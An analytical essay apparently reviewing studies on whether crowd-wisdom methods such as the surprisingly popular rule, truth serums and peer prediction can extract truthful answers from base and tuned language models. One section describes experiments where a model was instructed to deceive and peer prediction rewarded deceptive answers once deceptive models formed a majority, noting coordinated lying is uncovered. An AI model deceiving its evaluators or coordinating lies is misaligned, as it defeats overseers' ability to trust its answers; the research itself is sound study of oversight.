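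A test of only misconceptions would miss errors like the one in the Canberra example, where the base model was already right. To find out whether the gap can be used to identify when the popular answer is wrong, researchers would need to also include questions where the popular answer is right.

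## Does the surprisingly popular rule work when language models do the voting?

Researchers can also apply the surprisingly popular rule to language models in its original form, by asking tuned models to vote on a question and forecast how others will vote, much as Prelec and colleagues asked people. This needs no base model, but some voters must know the answer when most don't, and the forecasts must allow for the majority's mistake.

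### Votes from five models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They used five tuned models from the Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. All five date from 2025 and are well behind current assistants. Each model answered every question 25 times, with some randomness in its sampling, for a pooled total of 125 votes per question. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the models what percentage of language models would answer yes.

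All the questions had two possible answers. The BoolQ questions are about facts, the Com2Sense questions are about whether a short scenario makes sense, and the Humanity's Last Exam questions are expert-level. The researchers also wrote questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended.

They compared the surprisingly popular rule with majority vote and three other methods: taking the most confident answer, weighting votes by confidence, and weighting votes by forecast popularity. None of the five consistently beat a single answer from one model. The table shows accuracy in per cent, calculated by combining each model's 25 votes separately and then averaging over the models.

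| Questions | Single answer | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (100) | 72.0 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (35) | 19.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 |
| Future events (100) | 50.7 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Com2Sense (100, four models) | 63.7 | 46.4 | 49.7 |

On the first three sets, the rule and majority vote are within half a point of each other. The Com2Sense figures seem more likely to be a scoring error than a real result. Single answers from the smaller gpt-oss model were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of the questions. For both to be true, an average of at least 39% of the votes must have been correct on the questions the majority got wrong. Majorities that narrow should often flip when the sampling changes, yet changing the amount of randomness changed the majority answer on Com2Sense in only 1.5% of cases.

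Every method scored about 50% on the questions about future events, so Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call these questions the clearest negative test. But if none of the models had any useful information about these events, no way of counting their votes could have helped.

The rule and majority vote score so alike partly because a model tends to repeat itself. Suppose all 25 votes are yes and the average forecast is 85%. The share of yes votes is higher than forecast, so the rule picks yes, as it would for any forecast below 100%. A unanimous vote would be strong evidence if the voters were independent, but here it may only mean that one model gave the same answer 25 times. The researchers also replaced missing forecasts with 50%, which pushes the rule further towards majority vote.

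### The result on Humanity's Last Exam

On the study's 35 exam questions, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reversed the rule, so that it picked whichever answer the rule rejects, and it scored 80%. They conclude that surprising popularity indicates a wrong answer on these questions. However, they report in their appendix that the rule produces large gains on the same exam.

Both statements can be true. With two possible answers, if the reversed rule scores 80%, the rule itself scores about 20%, or 7 questions out of 35. The paper also gives a baseline accuracy of 5.7%, or 2 out of 35. If this is the score of the pooled majority vote, as seems likely, the rule more than tripled it, but both scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

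Reversing the majority vote would have scored 94%, compared with 80% for reversing the rule, so the 80% mostly reflects how often the models were wrong. It's poor evidence that the gap between votes and forecasts is misleading, since using that gap made the result more accurate. But the improvement was only five questions, and when the models voted separately, the rule beat majority vote only for the largest Qwen model, by 25% to 20%. It tied or did slightly worse for the other four.

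How the exam was made probably explains the very low scores. Its makers tested each question on leading models and kept the ones they got wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a newer model that resembles the earlier ones will tend to give the same wrong answer. TruthfulQA has a similar bias because of how its questions were selected. Someone asking ordinary questions wouldn't know when to reverse the models' answers.

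### Shared mistakes

Adding voters helps most when their mistakes are independent. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, so such questions are a poor test of whether models share specific mistakes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore also sampled 200 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and did the same for problems from AIME, a harder competition.

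On MATH problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of all the model's wrong answers, depending on the model. On AIME, the figure was 20% to 63%. When several models got the same MATH problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Adding a different model to the crowd therefore often adds another vote for the same mistake.

To see whether models agree even when no answer is correct, the researchers gave them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Some pairs of models scored as high as 0.35. Kappa accounts for a model's general preference for one letter, so these models must have reacted to the strings in similar ways.

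Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this agreement to biases the models have in common, separate from any shared knowledge, but the cause may be simpler. If the characters were drawn evenly from the standard printable set, about three quarters of the strings would contain a capital A, B, C or D, and two models could agree by choosing a letter they saw in the string. The votes are not independent in either case, but this kind of agreement is little evidence of shared false beliefs.

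The study also found that models were better at predicting each other's answers than at judging whether an answer was true. Their forecasts of the vote correlated strongly with the actual vote, while their stated confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy. The comparison is not quite even, because a model can forecast the vote well just by assuming that the others will answer as it does. Even so, accurate forecasts don't help the rule, which works only when voters underestimate support for the true answer.

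A later version of the study, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, keeps the main conclusion and suggests a different use for agreement between models, as a warning that a question needs checking with a search, a tool or a person.

Combining models can still help if someone has the answers to earlier questions, which the surprisingly popular rule doesn't need. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for the probability of events from a prediction market, a site where people bet on what will happen. A simple statistical model used 160 questions with known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each language model. On 94 later questions, which were settled after all the language models' training data ended, the statistical model's forecasts had a smaller average squared error than those of any single language model. The language models' mistakes must have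 differed enough for combining them to help.

### Forecasts from past agreement

Researchers can estimate models' forecasts of each other's answers from how often the models have agreed before, instead of asking for the forecasts directly. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) had several models answer thousands of multiple-choice questions. If model 2 has chosen A on 80% of the questions where model 1 chose A, a vote for A from model 1 implies an 80% forecast that model 2 will also choose A.

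Before doing this, they randomly shuffled the options on each question, so that the correct answer was equally likely to carry any letter. This simplifies the calculation but removes the information the rule relies on in human crowds. People forecast many yes votes on the Philadelphia question because they know how tempting that answer is. After shuffling, the letter A may mark a popular mistake on one question and the correct answer on another, so a forecast based on letters can't show that a particular question has a tempting wrong answer, even if every model chooses it.

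The effect is easy to see with two options. Let $c_j$ be how often model $j$ agrees with the other models on average, and assume that no model prefers one letter. Each vote for A from model $j$ adds $c_j$ to the predicted number of votes for A, and each vote for B adds $1-c_j$. Subtracting this prediction from the actual number of votes for A leaves

$$\sum_{j \text{ votes A}} (1-c_j) \;-\; \sum_{j \text{ votes B}} (1-c_j)$$

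and the rule picks A if the result is positive. So the rule has become a weighted vote in which a model counts for more if it usually disagrees with the others. When mistakes are independent, the models that disagree most are the least accurate ones.

Ai and colleagues propose an alternative called inverse surprising popularity. It subtracts the forecast that each model's vote would have implied if the model had chosen a different option. With two options, this gives

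$$\sum_{j \text{ votes A}} c_j \;-\; \sum_{j \text{ votes B}} c_j$$

which gives more weight to models that usually agree with the others. This is not the reversed rule that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested. If every model votes for A, inverse surprising popularity picks A, while the reversed rule picks B.

In an example from Ai and colleagues, two of four models are always right and the other two guess between two options. On average, the accurate models agree with the others 2/3 of the time, and the guessers agree with the others 1/2 of the time. A quarter of the time, both guessers are wrong and the vote is tied. The surprisingly popular rule then gives the correct answer a weight of 1/3 + 1/3 and the wrong answer 1/2 + 1/2, so it picks the wrong one. The inverse rule gives the correct answer 4/3 and the wrong answer 1, so it picks the correct one. Overall, the surprisingly popular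 rule is right 75% of the time, majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time, and the inverse rule is always right.

Ai and colleagues also prove a theorem that ranks the inverse rule above majority vote, and majority vote above the surprisingly popular rule. The ranking is by the correct answer's average margin, which is the number of votes it gets minus the number the method predicts. The theorem assumes that each model does at least as well as guessing and that the models' answers are independent once the correct answer is fixed.

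A larger average margin doesn't always mean more correct choices. If all the models agree with each other equally often, they all get the same weight and the three methods always pick the same answer. The methods' margins still differ, in the order given by the theorem.

The order did hold for accuracy in a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. With two options, the surprisingly popular rule scored 79.9%, majority vote 85.1% and the inverse rule 90.5%. The methods differ here only when the vote is tied. The surprisingly popular and inverse rules then always make opposite choices, so one gained about as much over majority vote as the other lost. With ten options, the scores were much closer, at 94.4%, 95.5% and 96.5% respectively.

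### Results on real questions

Ai and colleagues then tested the methods on three datasets. In UltraFeedback, the models choose the better of two answers, and in MMLU they answer exam questions with four options each. The third dataset comes from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers by phone, and the models predict whether a woman will listen to the next message. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a group of four models: GPT-4o, Phi-4, a Qwen model and a Llama model.

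| Dataset | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule | Inverse rule | Weighted by estimated accuracy | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| ARMMAN | 85.2 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

They also replaced some of these models with weaker ones from the same families, which gave 16 groups in all. Across the three datasets, the inverse rule beat majority vote in 46 of 48 comparisons. The surprisingly popular rule lost to majority vote in all 16 groups on MMLU and in 12 on ARMMAN. On UltraFeedback it beat majority vote in 15 groups, contrary to the order in the theorem.

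Preferences for particular option letters may explain this exception. On ARMMAN, GPT-3.5 chose option A 76% of the time, while the smaller Qwen model chose it only 21% of the time. Ai and colleagues saw similar preferences in weaker models on the other datasets. Forecasts based on past answers include these preferences, so subtracting the forecasts corrects for them. This would help both rules about equally, and on UltraFeedback they scored within about 0.1 points of each other in 15 of the 16 groups. If so, the rule's success there comes from correcting for letter preferences rather than from an informed minority.

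The method in the fifth column of the table weights each vote by the model's estimated accuracy. With two options, the best weight for a model that is right with probability $x$ is $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$. Ai and colleagues estimate $x$ without an answer key. If two models make independent mistakes, they agree with probability

$$x_i x_j + (1-x_i)(1-x_j)$$

because they are either both right or both wrong. Three models give three such equations, which is enough to find all three accuracies. For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, provided that each model does better than guessing.

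This calculation goes wrong when models share misconceptions, because it treats agreement on a mistake as a sign of accuracy. Ai and colleagues tested the methods on the 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Majority vote is bound to do badly on questions selected this way, and it scored 17.2%. The inverse rule scored 18.7%, and the accuracy-weighted vote scored 24.8%, which is about what guessing among four options would give.

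### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

The peer truth serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score each report by comparing it with other people's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* applies a different version to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely model $t$ is to give its answer $a_t$, both before and after reading the answer $a_s$ from model $s$. The answer from model $s$ then earns

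$$\log P_{\text{expert}}(a_t \mid a_s) - \log P_{\text{expert}}(a_t)$$

which is the pointwise mutual information between the two answers. An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what other models will say. The reasoning is that a well-informed model can often guess where others will go wrong, while a poorly informed one can't predict what a better-informed one knows.

The expert doesn't need to know the correct answer. In the training experiment, it had 135 million parameters, while the four models it scored had 8 billion each. One of the four was instructed to deceive. Training on the expert's scores restored more of the accuracy lost to deceptive training than using a 7-billion-parameter model as a judge did. In a separate test of distinguishing honest from deceptive answers, judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction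 still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

One theorem shows that if all the models and experts share a prior about how everyone's answers are related, each model expects to do best by answering honestly, provided the others do too. A second theorem allows different priors, but it requires large groups of models and experts whose priors come from the same population. Neither theorem covers models that coordinate their lies.

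Honest answers can still be wrong, and the score may favour a shared mistake. In an invented example, the expert predicts that 80% of models will mistakenly answer that Adam and Eve ate an apple. This prediction rises to 87.5% after the expert is shown one model's answer of "an apple", and falls to 50% if the answer shown is "no fruit is named".

| Answer being scored | Score if the other model says "an apple" | Score if the other model says "no fruit is named" | Average if 80% say "an apple" |
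|---|---|---|---|
| An apple | 0.09 | −0.47 | −0.02 |
| No fruit is named | −0.47 | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A model that favours "no fruit is named" and shares the expert's prior predicts that half of the others will agree with it. Its expected score is 0.22 for that answer and −0.19 for "an apple", so it should answer honestly to maximise its expected score. But if 80% of the models answer "an apple", that answer has the higher average score, and training on the scores would reinforce it. If only 70% did, fewer than the expert expected, the correct answer would have the higher average, −0.05 against −0.08. The score therefore depends on how an answer's popularity compares with expectations, as the surprisingly popular rule does, but it can still favour a mistake that is as popular as expected.

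The training results fit this distinction between honesty and truth. Peer prediction helped the model that had learned to deceive but had little effect on an ordinary Llama model.

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) score models over many questions at once. Several models judge whether another model's answers are correct, and a two-by-two table for each pair of judges counts how often they gave each combination of verdicts. Each judge's reward is based on the table's determinant, which is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. If both judges said "correct" five times and "incorrect" three times, and they disagreed once in each direction, the determinant is 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14. A judge that says "correct" every time gets zero.

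The paper reports accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods. However, the reward can't distinguish shared knowledge from shared mistakes, and the method takes the judges' majority vote as its final verdict.

### The truth serum as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum with a crowd of 64 answers from the same model, and their training made the model less likely to give in to a user. The answers share a prior because they come from one network with the same prompt. Each answer is a random sample from what the network tends to say, and Mytsyk and colleagues treat it as a voter's private evidence. But the sample is evidence about the model's own belief, not about the world. They acknowledge that if the belief were wrong, the reward would preserve the error.

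Their accuracy figures are consistent with this. Accuracy improved only when the question came with a user's opinion, and fell by 2 percentage points when the question came alone. The model became better at keeping to its answers without becoming more knowledgeable. A group of honest answers also earns the same reward as a group in which every answer is reversed. Training seems to avoid the reversed pattern because a tuned model starts out mostly honest.

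Other results make it less clear that the truth serum's reward for surprisingly popular answers caused the improvement. Training on only the part of the reward that scores answers made the model give the same answer to every question. Training on only the forecast part, which doesn't depend on the model's own answer, still lowered the rate at which the model changed its answers by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward. Mytsyk and colleagues have no tested explanation for this.

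The effect also varied between models. With the ordinary prompt, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size changed their answers 1 to 3 points more often after training. Differences this small could be chance, since the test had only 100 questions and the researchers ran each experiment once.

The forecasts in this study are unusual because the model is prompted to predict what percentage of people would answer "true", but the reward compares that forecast with the model's own 64 answers. At the start of training, the reward therefore compares the model's votes with its prediction of what people would say, which is close to comparing a tuned model with its base. But because the forecast part of the reward rewards the model for predicting its own answers, training gradually pushes the forecast away from what people would say and towards those answers.

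## Which conditions of the rule fail for a base and a tuned model?

Human voters don't know which answer is true, so when they forecast a vote, they underestimate on average how many people will choose the true answer. The theorem behind the surprisingly popular rule relies on this underestimate. It also relies on a crowd whose members hold different evidence, vote honestly and forecast each other's votes.

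### Forecasters who don't know the answer

In the proof, a voter who gives the true answer probability $w$ underestimates its share of the vote by

$$V_{\text{actual}} - \text{forecast} = (1-w)\,(V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{other}})$$

Here $V_{\text{other}}$ is the share of the vote the answer would have got if it were false, so the surprise is the voter's doubt multiplied by the difference between the answer's share if true and its share if false. On the Philadelphia question, the average doubt is one half and the difference is about 29 points, so the surprise is about 14 points.

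A base model's training text comes from the world in which Harrisburg is the capital. Suppose that this text repeated the Philadelphia question many times and that 67% of the replies said yes. The model would then minimize its training loss by predicting 67%, whereas human voters forecast 81%. If the votes came from the same writers, each answer's share would equal its forecast. No answer would be more popular than predicted, so the rule could not choose one.

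A model can predict 67% just by copying a frequency. Human forecasts also reflect how people would have voted if Philadelphia had been the capital, which can't be inferred from the frequency alone. In this respect, a base model is a better substitute for the votes than for the forecast.

With a perfect base model, the result depends entirely on tuning. The rule picks yes if the tuned model gives yes a probability above 67%, and no if the probability is lower. With human forecasts, the threshold would have been 81%.

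Real base models predict imperfectly, so some gap between predicted and actual votes could remain. A model that has rarely seen this question has to generalise from questions about other large cities, and it may overestimate the yes votes as people do. But it may also predict 60%, and then even the real crowd's 67% would make the wrong answer surprisingly popular. Ideal voters can't make that error because their forecasts always fall between 67% and 95%. A base model's forecasts can fall outside that range, and its useful overestimates should shrink as models get better at predicting text.

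### Votes and forecasts from one population

Comparing votes with forecasts works because both concern the same people. For a base and a tuned model, the difference in an answer's probability has two parts:

$$p_{\text{tuned}} - p_{\text{base}} = (p_{\text{tuned}} - V_{\text{writers}}) + (V_{\text{writers}} - p_{\text{base}})$$

Here $V_{\text{writers}}$ is the share of writers who give the answer. The first bracket is the difference between the tuned model and the writers, and this difference has no counterpart in the theorem. The second bracket is the base model's forecasting error, which is the kind of error the rule uses. If the base model predicts perfectly, only the first bracket remains.

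This can make the rule fail on a question that it gets right with human votes and forecasts. In the model from Prelec and colleagues, 67% of voters correctly say yes, Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, while the forecast for yes is 42%, so the rule picks yes. If a perfect base model supplies the forecast, it rises to 67%, and if a tuned model that hedges slightly supplies the votes, yes might get 60%. Yes is then below its forecast, so the rule picks no, even though most people were right.

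A tuned model also imitates a crowd poorly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer survey questions as people of different ages, incomes and political parties. When they asked a simulated person the same question 50 times, all 50 answers were the same in 57% of cases. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model chose 42 in 78% of its replies.

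Tuning makes this narrowing worse. Jang and colleagues asked models to produce answers in set proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For OLMo-2, the error was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after imitation training, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.20 to 0.54 with tuning. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, but not on instructions, had an error of 0.17, so extra training alone doesn't explain the increase.

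Those experiments tested whether models could vary their answers on request. A tuned model may still split its probability between two factual answers, but that split reflects one network's uncertainty about what to write, not how many people hold each view or what evidence they have.

### What evidence does tuning add?

In the theorem, votes are informative because each voter has private evidence. The tuned model starts from the base model's weights, and the base model has already trained on encyclopedias and on text by people who know that Harrisburg is the capital. Tuning mainly adds the example answers and the judges' preferences.

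A rise in an answer's probability is evidence for that answer if

$$\frac{P(\text{tuning raises } a \mid a \text{ true})}{P(\text{tuning raises } a \mid a \text{ false})} > 1$$

This is the ratio from the proof, with a rise replacing a vote. The ratio may be one or less if judges can't check a claim or if they share the popular mistake. If tuning also helps the model use what it learned from text, the ratio can be high even if the judges supplied few facts.

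A ratio above one still doesn't justify choosing the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tuning raises the less popular of two answers on 60% of the questions where it is true and 20% of those where it is false. A rise then triples the odds that the less popular answer is true. If that answer is true on one question in five, a rise takes its odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. The popular answer is still more likely to be true, but the rule selects the less popular one.

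Human crowds overcome weak evidence by being large. In the Philadelphia example, one no vote makes "no" 83% likely, while the vote share of an infinite crowd identifies the right answer with certainty. Sampling a tuned model repeatedly doesn't have this effect, because every sample comes from the same weights. Adding other models helps less than adding people would, since models often share mistakes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that groups of language models rarely contain the informed minority that the rule needs.

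### Honest votes

The theory treats a vote as a function of the voter's evidence, but a tuned model's answer also depends on what judges approve of. The harm depends on how that approval relates to the truth. If judges would reward a confident "yes" equally whether or not Philadelphia were the capital, tuning would raise the probability of "yes" by the same amount either way, so the rise would not indicate whether Philadelphia is the capital. If judges prefer a misconception to its correction, tuning raises the probability of the wrong answer.

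The Bayesian truth serum encourages human voters to be honest. Liu points out in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* that language models are not strategic agents and that the confidence they state is a sample of text, not a coherent probability. A payment can't influence a model whose training has finished, so the score can matter only during training, as in the experiments by Mytsyk and colleagues.

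Even then, scoring answers against each other requires enough honest voters. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports that, in a test with four models, peer prediction favoured honest answers when one model was deceptive but deceptive answers when two or three were. Assistants tuned on similar judgements may all share a bias, which would leave no honest majority to score them against.

The base model does better than the tuned model on honest forecasting. McCoy suggests paying human forecasters according to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their forecast and the actual vote. Base training minimises this divergence between the model's predictions and the text, so it directly rewards accurate forecasts. However, it also pushes the forecasts towards an accuracy that removes the gap between predicted and actual votes, which the rule needs.

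### Can hidden knowledge replace the missing conditions?

The best defence of the proposal is that tuning doesn't need to add facts. A base model may contain the right answer but give it a low probability because people seldom write it. Judges could reward accuracy on questions they can check, and the model could learn to answer accurately even on questions that no judge could check. A small amount of evidence from tuning would then bring out much more evidence already in the base model. Laubrock's work on negated statements supports part of this, since tuning led several models to use information that their base versions contained but did not use.

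But we can't tell which general habit a model has learned from training on questions that judges can check. It might give the answer its information best supports, or the answer a careful judge would believe. These habits produce the same answers when the judge is right but differ when the judge shares a popular mistake, which is where a method for overturning popular answers would be most valuable. The defence is therefore stronger for misconceptions that experts have publicly corrected than for errors that nearly everyone still makes.

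This argument also doesn't restore the theorem's guarantee. It replaces a claim about what voters can infer with a claim about how tuning generalises, and researchers have to test that claim for each model and kind of question.

### How much forecasting error can the rule tolerate?

Human forecasters don't have to follow the theory exactly, so a base model might not have to either. The Philadelphia example shows which departures from the theory are harmless.

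| How everyone forecasts | Average forecast of yes votes | Actual yes votes | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ideal voters | 81% | 67% | No |
| Only for the world they find more likely | 86% | 67% | No |
| From the shared prior, ignoring their own evidence | 83% | 67% | No |
| With perfect knowledge of the vote | 67% | 67% | Neither |

The third row is an extreme form of false uniqueness, in which people give their own answer too little weight when forecasting what others will say. McCoy found signs of this in 50% to 75% of respondents, depending on the study. For each person, McCoy tested whether their own answer helped predict the vote after accounting for their forecast. If it did, the person had left useful information out of the forecast. The rule still works despite this error because the forecasts still fall between the vote shares in the two possible worlds.

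The last row describes the perfect text predictor. In an infinite crowd, a few uncertain voters would be enough for the rule to work. If 90% of voters forecast 67% and the rest forecast an average of 81%, the overall forecast is 68%, and "no" still wins. In a crowd of 30, though, the yes share typically varies by about nine points by chance, which would hide a surprise of just over one point.

The rule therefore works better with some vague or biased forecasts than with accurate ones. This holds only if the forecasts are of the right votes, so it doesn't correct for comparing a tuned assistant with people who write on the web.

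### Closer copies of the rule

Changing which model votes and which one forecasts can restore some of the conditions.

| Votes | Forecasts | Conditions restored | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model writing as many people | A tuned model | One population, varied voters, less influence from judges | Each half separately, on opinions |
| Several tuned models | The same models | One population | Yes, with no consistent gain over majority vote |
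| A base model given the full question | The same base model, with the key details removed | One population, doubt about the answer | Only in a cruder form |
| Real people | A tuned model, once for each possible answer | One population, vote shares in both possible worlds | Apparently not |

#### Base models as voters, tuned models as forecasters

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the first design. It tests three pairs of base and tuned models on 59 questions from a Pew survey of Americans' economic opinions. In one test, the models replied in their own words as individual survey participants, and another model matched the replies to the survey's options. In the other, the models forecast the percentages directly. The table gives the total variation distance from the real survey results, averaged over the whole population and six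 groups, such as Democrats and Protestants.

| Model pair | Base, as participants | Tuned, as participants | Base, forecasting | Tuned, forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were much better at playing the participants, and tuned models were usually better at forecasting. Jang and colleagues found a similar contrast within GPT-4o. Its error on survey questions was 0.46 when they pooled the answers of simulated people and 0.22 when they asked it for the percentages in a single reply. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) gives models life stories so that they answer as different people. No tuned model in its tests beat the base models on both representativeness and consistency.

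These results suggest swapping the two roles in the original proposal. A base model writing as many people produces more varied votes, and a tuned model can forecast how those same people vote. The simulated voters' evidence would then come from what different people have written, including jokes and lies, and judges' preferences would influence the votes less.

The design doesn't restore the useful forecasting error. In two of the three pairs, the tuned model's forecasts were closer to the real survey than the base model's simulated votes were. Much of the difference between votes and forecasts could therefore come from errors in the votes, whereas in a human crowd the votes are whatever the voters choose. The simulated votes were off by about 0.25, which is more than the surprise on the Philadelphia question, 0.14 by the same measure. Factual questions may give different results, but nobody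 seems to have tried the complete rule on them.

Better models may not solve this. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger tuned model, forecast the survey with an error of 0.14. As its forecasts approach the real percentages, the surprise disappears, as it does with a perfect base model.

Simulated voters can also be right so often that a majority vote is enough to find the answer. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) asked simulated people ten general knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. With one model, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer to all ten. This was more likely with larger and more aligned models.

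#### Tuned models in both roles

If tuned models forecast each other's answers, the votes and forecasts concern the same population. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested this, and so did Liu, who had four models judge 871 code review items. In Liu's test, the surprisingly popular rule and several versions of the truth serum were each about one point less accurate than majority vote, a small but statistically significant loss. The pattern was the same on 150 questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC.

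Liu blames broken assumptions, including independence, which fails because shared training data makes the models' answers depend on each other. Ai and colleagues suggest instead that capable language models have fewer of the systematic biases that the rule corrects in people. That may explain results on questions most models get right, but not failures on questions where they share a mistake.

The truth serum versions were more useful for judging how far to trust an answer. They reduced expected calibration error, the average mismatch between a method's confidence and its accuracy, by 21% to 32% compared with majority vote. Liu attributes this to a shift towards moderate probabilities, which makes the methods less overconfident but also somewhat less accurate.

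#### Hiding the key details from the forecaster

A base model could supply both the votes and the forecast if the researcher removed the details that identify the question before asking for the forecast. Goel suggests something similar for the question about which Dutch city is home to the government, where the prior could come from a similar question about the headquarters of an unnamed organisation. For the Philadelphia question, the researcher would get the votes from the full question and the forecast from a question about whether an unnamed large city is its state's capital.

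The forecast would then average over cities that are capitals and cities that aren't, much as a person would if they didn't know whether a city was a capital. Both numbers would also describe the same population of writers. Goel's experiments on TruthfulQA removed everything except a question mark, so they don't test this version.

It is hard to decide how much to remove. Philadelphia is more famous than most large cities and attracts more mistaken yes votes. If the average for large cities were 60%, Philadelphia's 67% would look surprisingly high, and the rule would pick yes. A fairer forecast would use cities that are about as tempting as Philadelphia, including both capitals, such as Boston, and non-capitals, such as Chicago. But someone would have to choose those cities without using the answer to the question about Philadelphia.

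#### Forecasting the vote in each possible world

A different solution does not rely on a forecasting error. For some questions with more than two answers, Prelec and colleagues propose working out what votes to expect if each answer were true, then choosing the answer whose expected votes match the real ones. They calculate the expected votes from the voters' forecasts and confidence ratings. In one of their examples, a coin either favours heads by two to one, favours tails by two to one, or is fair. If the voters' tosses split evenly, the coin must be fair.

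A researcher could estimate these shares by asking a tuned model what percentage of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and what percentage would if it weren't. If the model answered 95% and 67%, and 67% of real people said yes, that would match the second case, so the answer would be no. Accurate forecasts would help here instead of removing the surprise.

The tuned model would have to estimate a vote in a world that doesn't exist, for which it has no direct data. It might also overestimate how many people know what it has learned, as humans often do. Because the two shares are only about 29 points apart, a 15-point error in the vote could make the rule select the wrong answer. The simulated votes in the Pew study were too inaccurate for this, so a first test should use real votes, such as the state capital answers that Prelec and colleagues collected.

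## What other methods separate what a model believes from what it expects people to say?

Measuring the tuned-minus-base gap requires two models. A simpler approach is to ask one tuned model both whether a statement is true and whether most people would say it is. If the model answers that, according to the Bible, Eve didn't eat an apple, but that most people would say she did, then its answers, at least, distinguish truth from popularity. Other methods look for the difference inside the network or in how consistent its answers are with one another.

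### Asking a model both questions

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most other people would. The two answers differed only about 10% of the time, mostly on sayings. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but predicted that most people would agree, and 12 of the 21 people who rated the statement did.

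This low rate may partly reflect the choice of statements. Nearly two thirds were opinions, and many of the others were facts that most people know, such as that the Pope leads the Catholic Church. Misconceptions would be a better test. The second question also asks only which side the majority takes, while the surprisingly popular rule requires a predicted percentage.

When models do give percentages, their own position can influence the estimates. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) used a story from a 1977 psychology experiment in which students vote on whether to write term papers individually or in groups. The prompt told the model which option it had chosen, then asked how many people would agree. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would prefer individual papers when told it had chosen them, and 40% when told it had chosen group work. All four models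 showed this effect in three of the four stories. Unlike an ideal voter's own answer, the assigned choice gave the model no evidence about what other people think.

A model's knowledge can also distort its forecasts. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), models playing survey participants were unrealistically good at a question about compound interest, which many real people got wrong by calculating simple interest. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models couldn't set aside what they knew to judge which exam questions students would find hard. Larger models agreed more with each other, but not reliably more with the students. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, 2026) found only a modest correlation between simulated and real survey answers on belief in misinformation.

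These results resemble the curse of knowledge in human forecasters, which can make the surprisingly popular rule select a misconception. A bad forecast matters less if the aim is only to find out what the model believes, because the model's answer about what is true can be used without the forecast.

That answer may still not be a firm belief. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8% when the prompt included misleading material, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer. By the working definition of belief used here, the model didn't believe many of its consistent answers, because it gave them up when the context changed.

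Xu and colleagues suggest also checking related facts. If a model gives the correct answer to the main question with frequency $p_0$, and to $m$ related questions with frequencies $p_1, \dots, p_m$, its score is

$$p_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

A model that always answers the main question correctly, but answers two related questions correctly 90% and 40% of the time, scores 0.6. In a test with misleading peers, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. The score predicts which answers will last, but calculating it requires knowing the correct answers to all the questions.

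### Training a probe on the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its answers. To build one, a researcher runs true and false statements through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. The researcher then fits a weight for each activation so that a weighted sum separates the two groups:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

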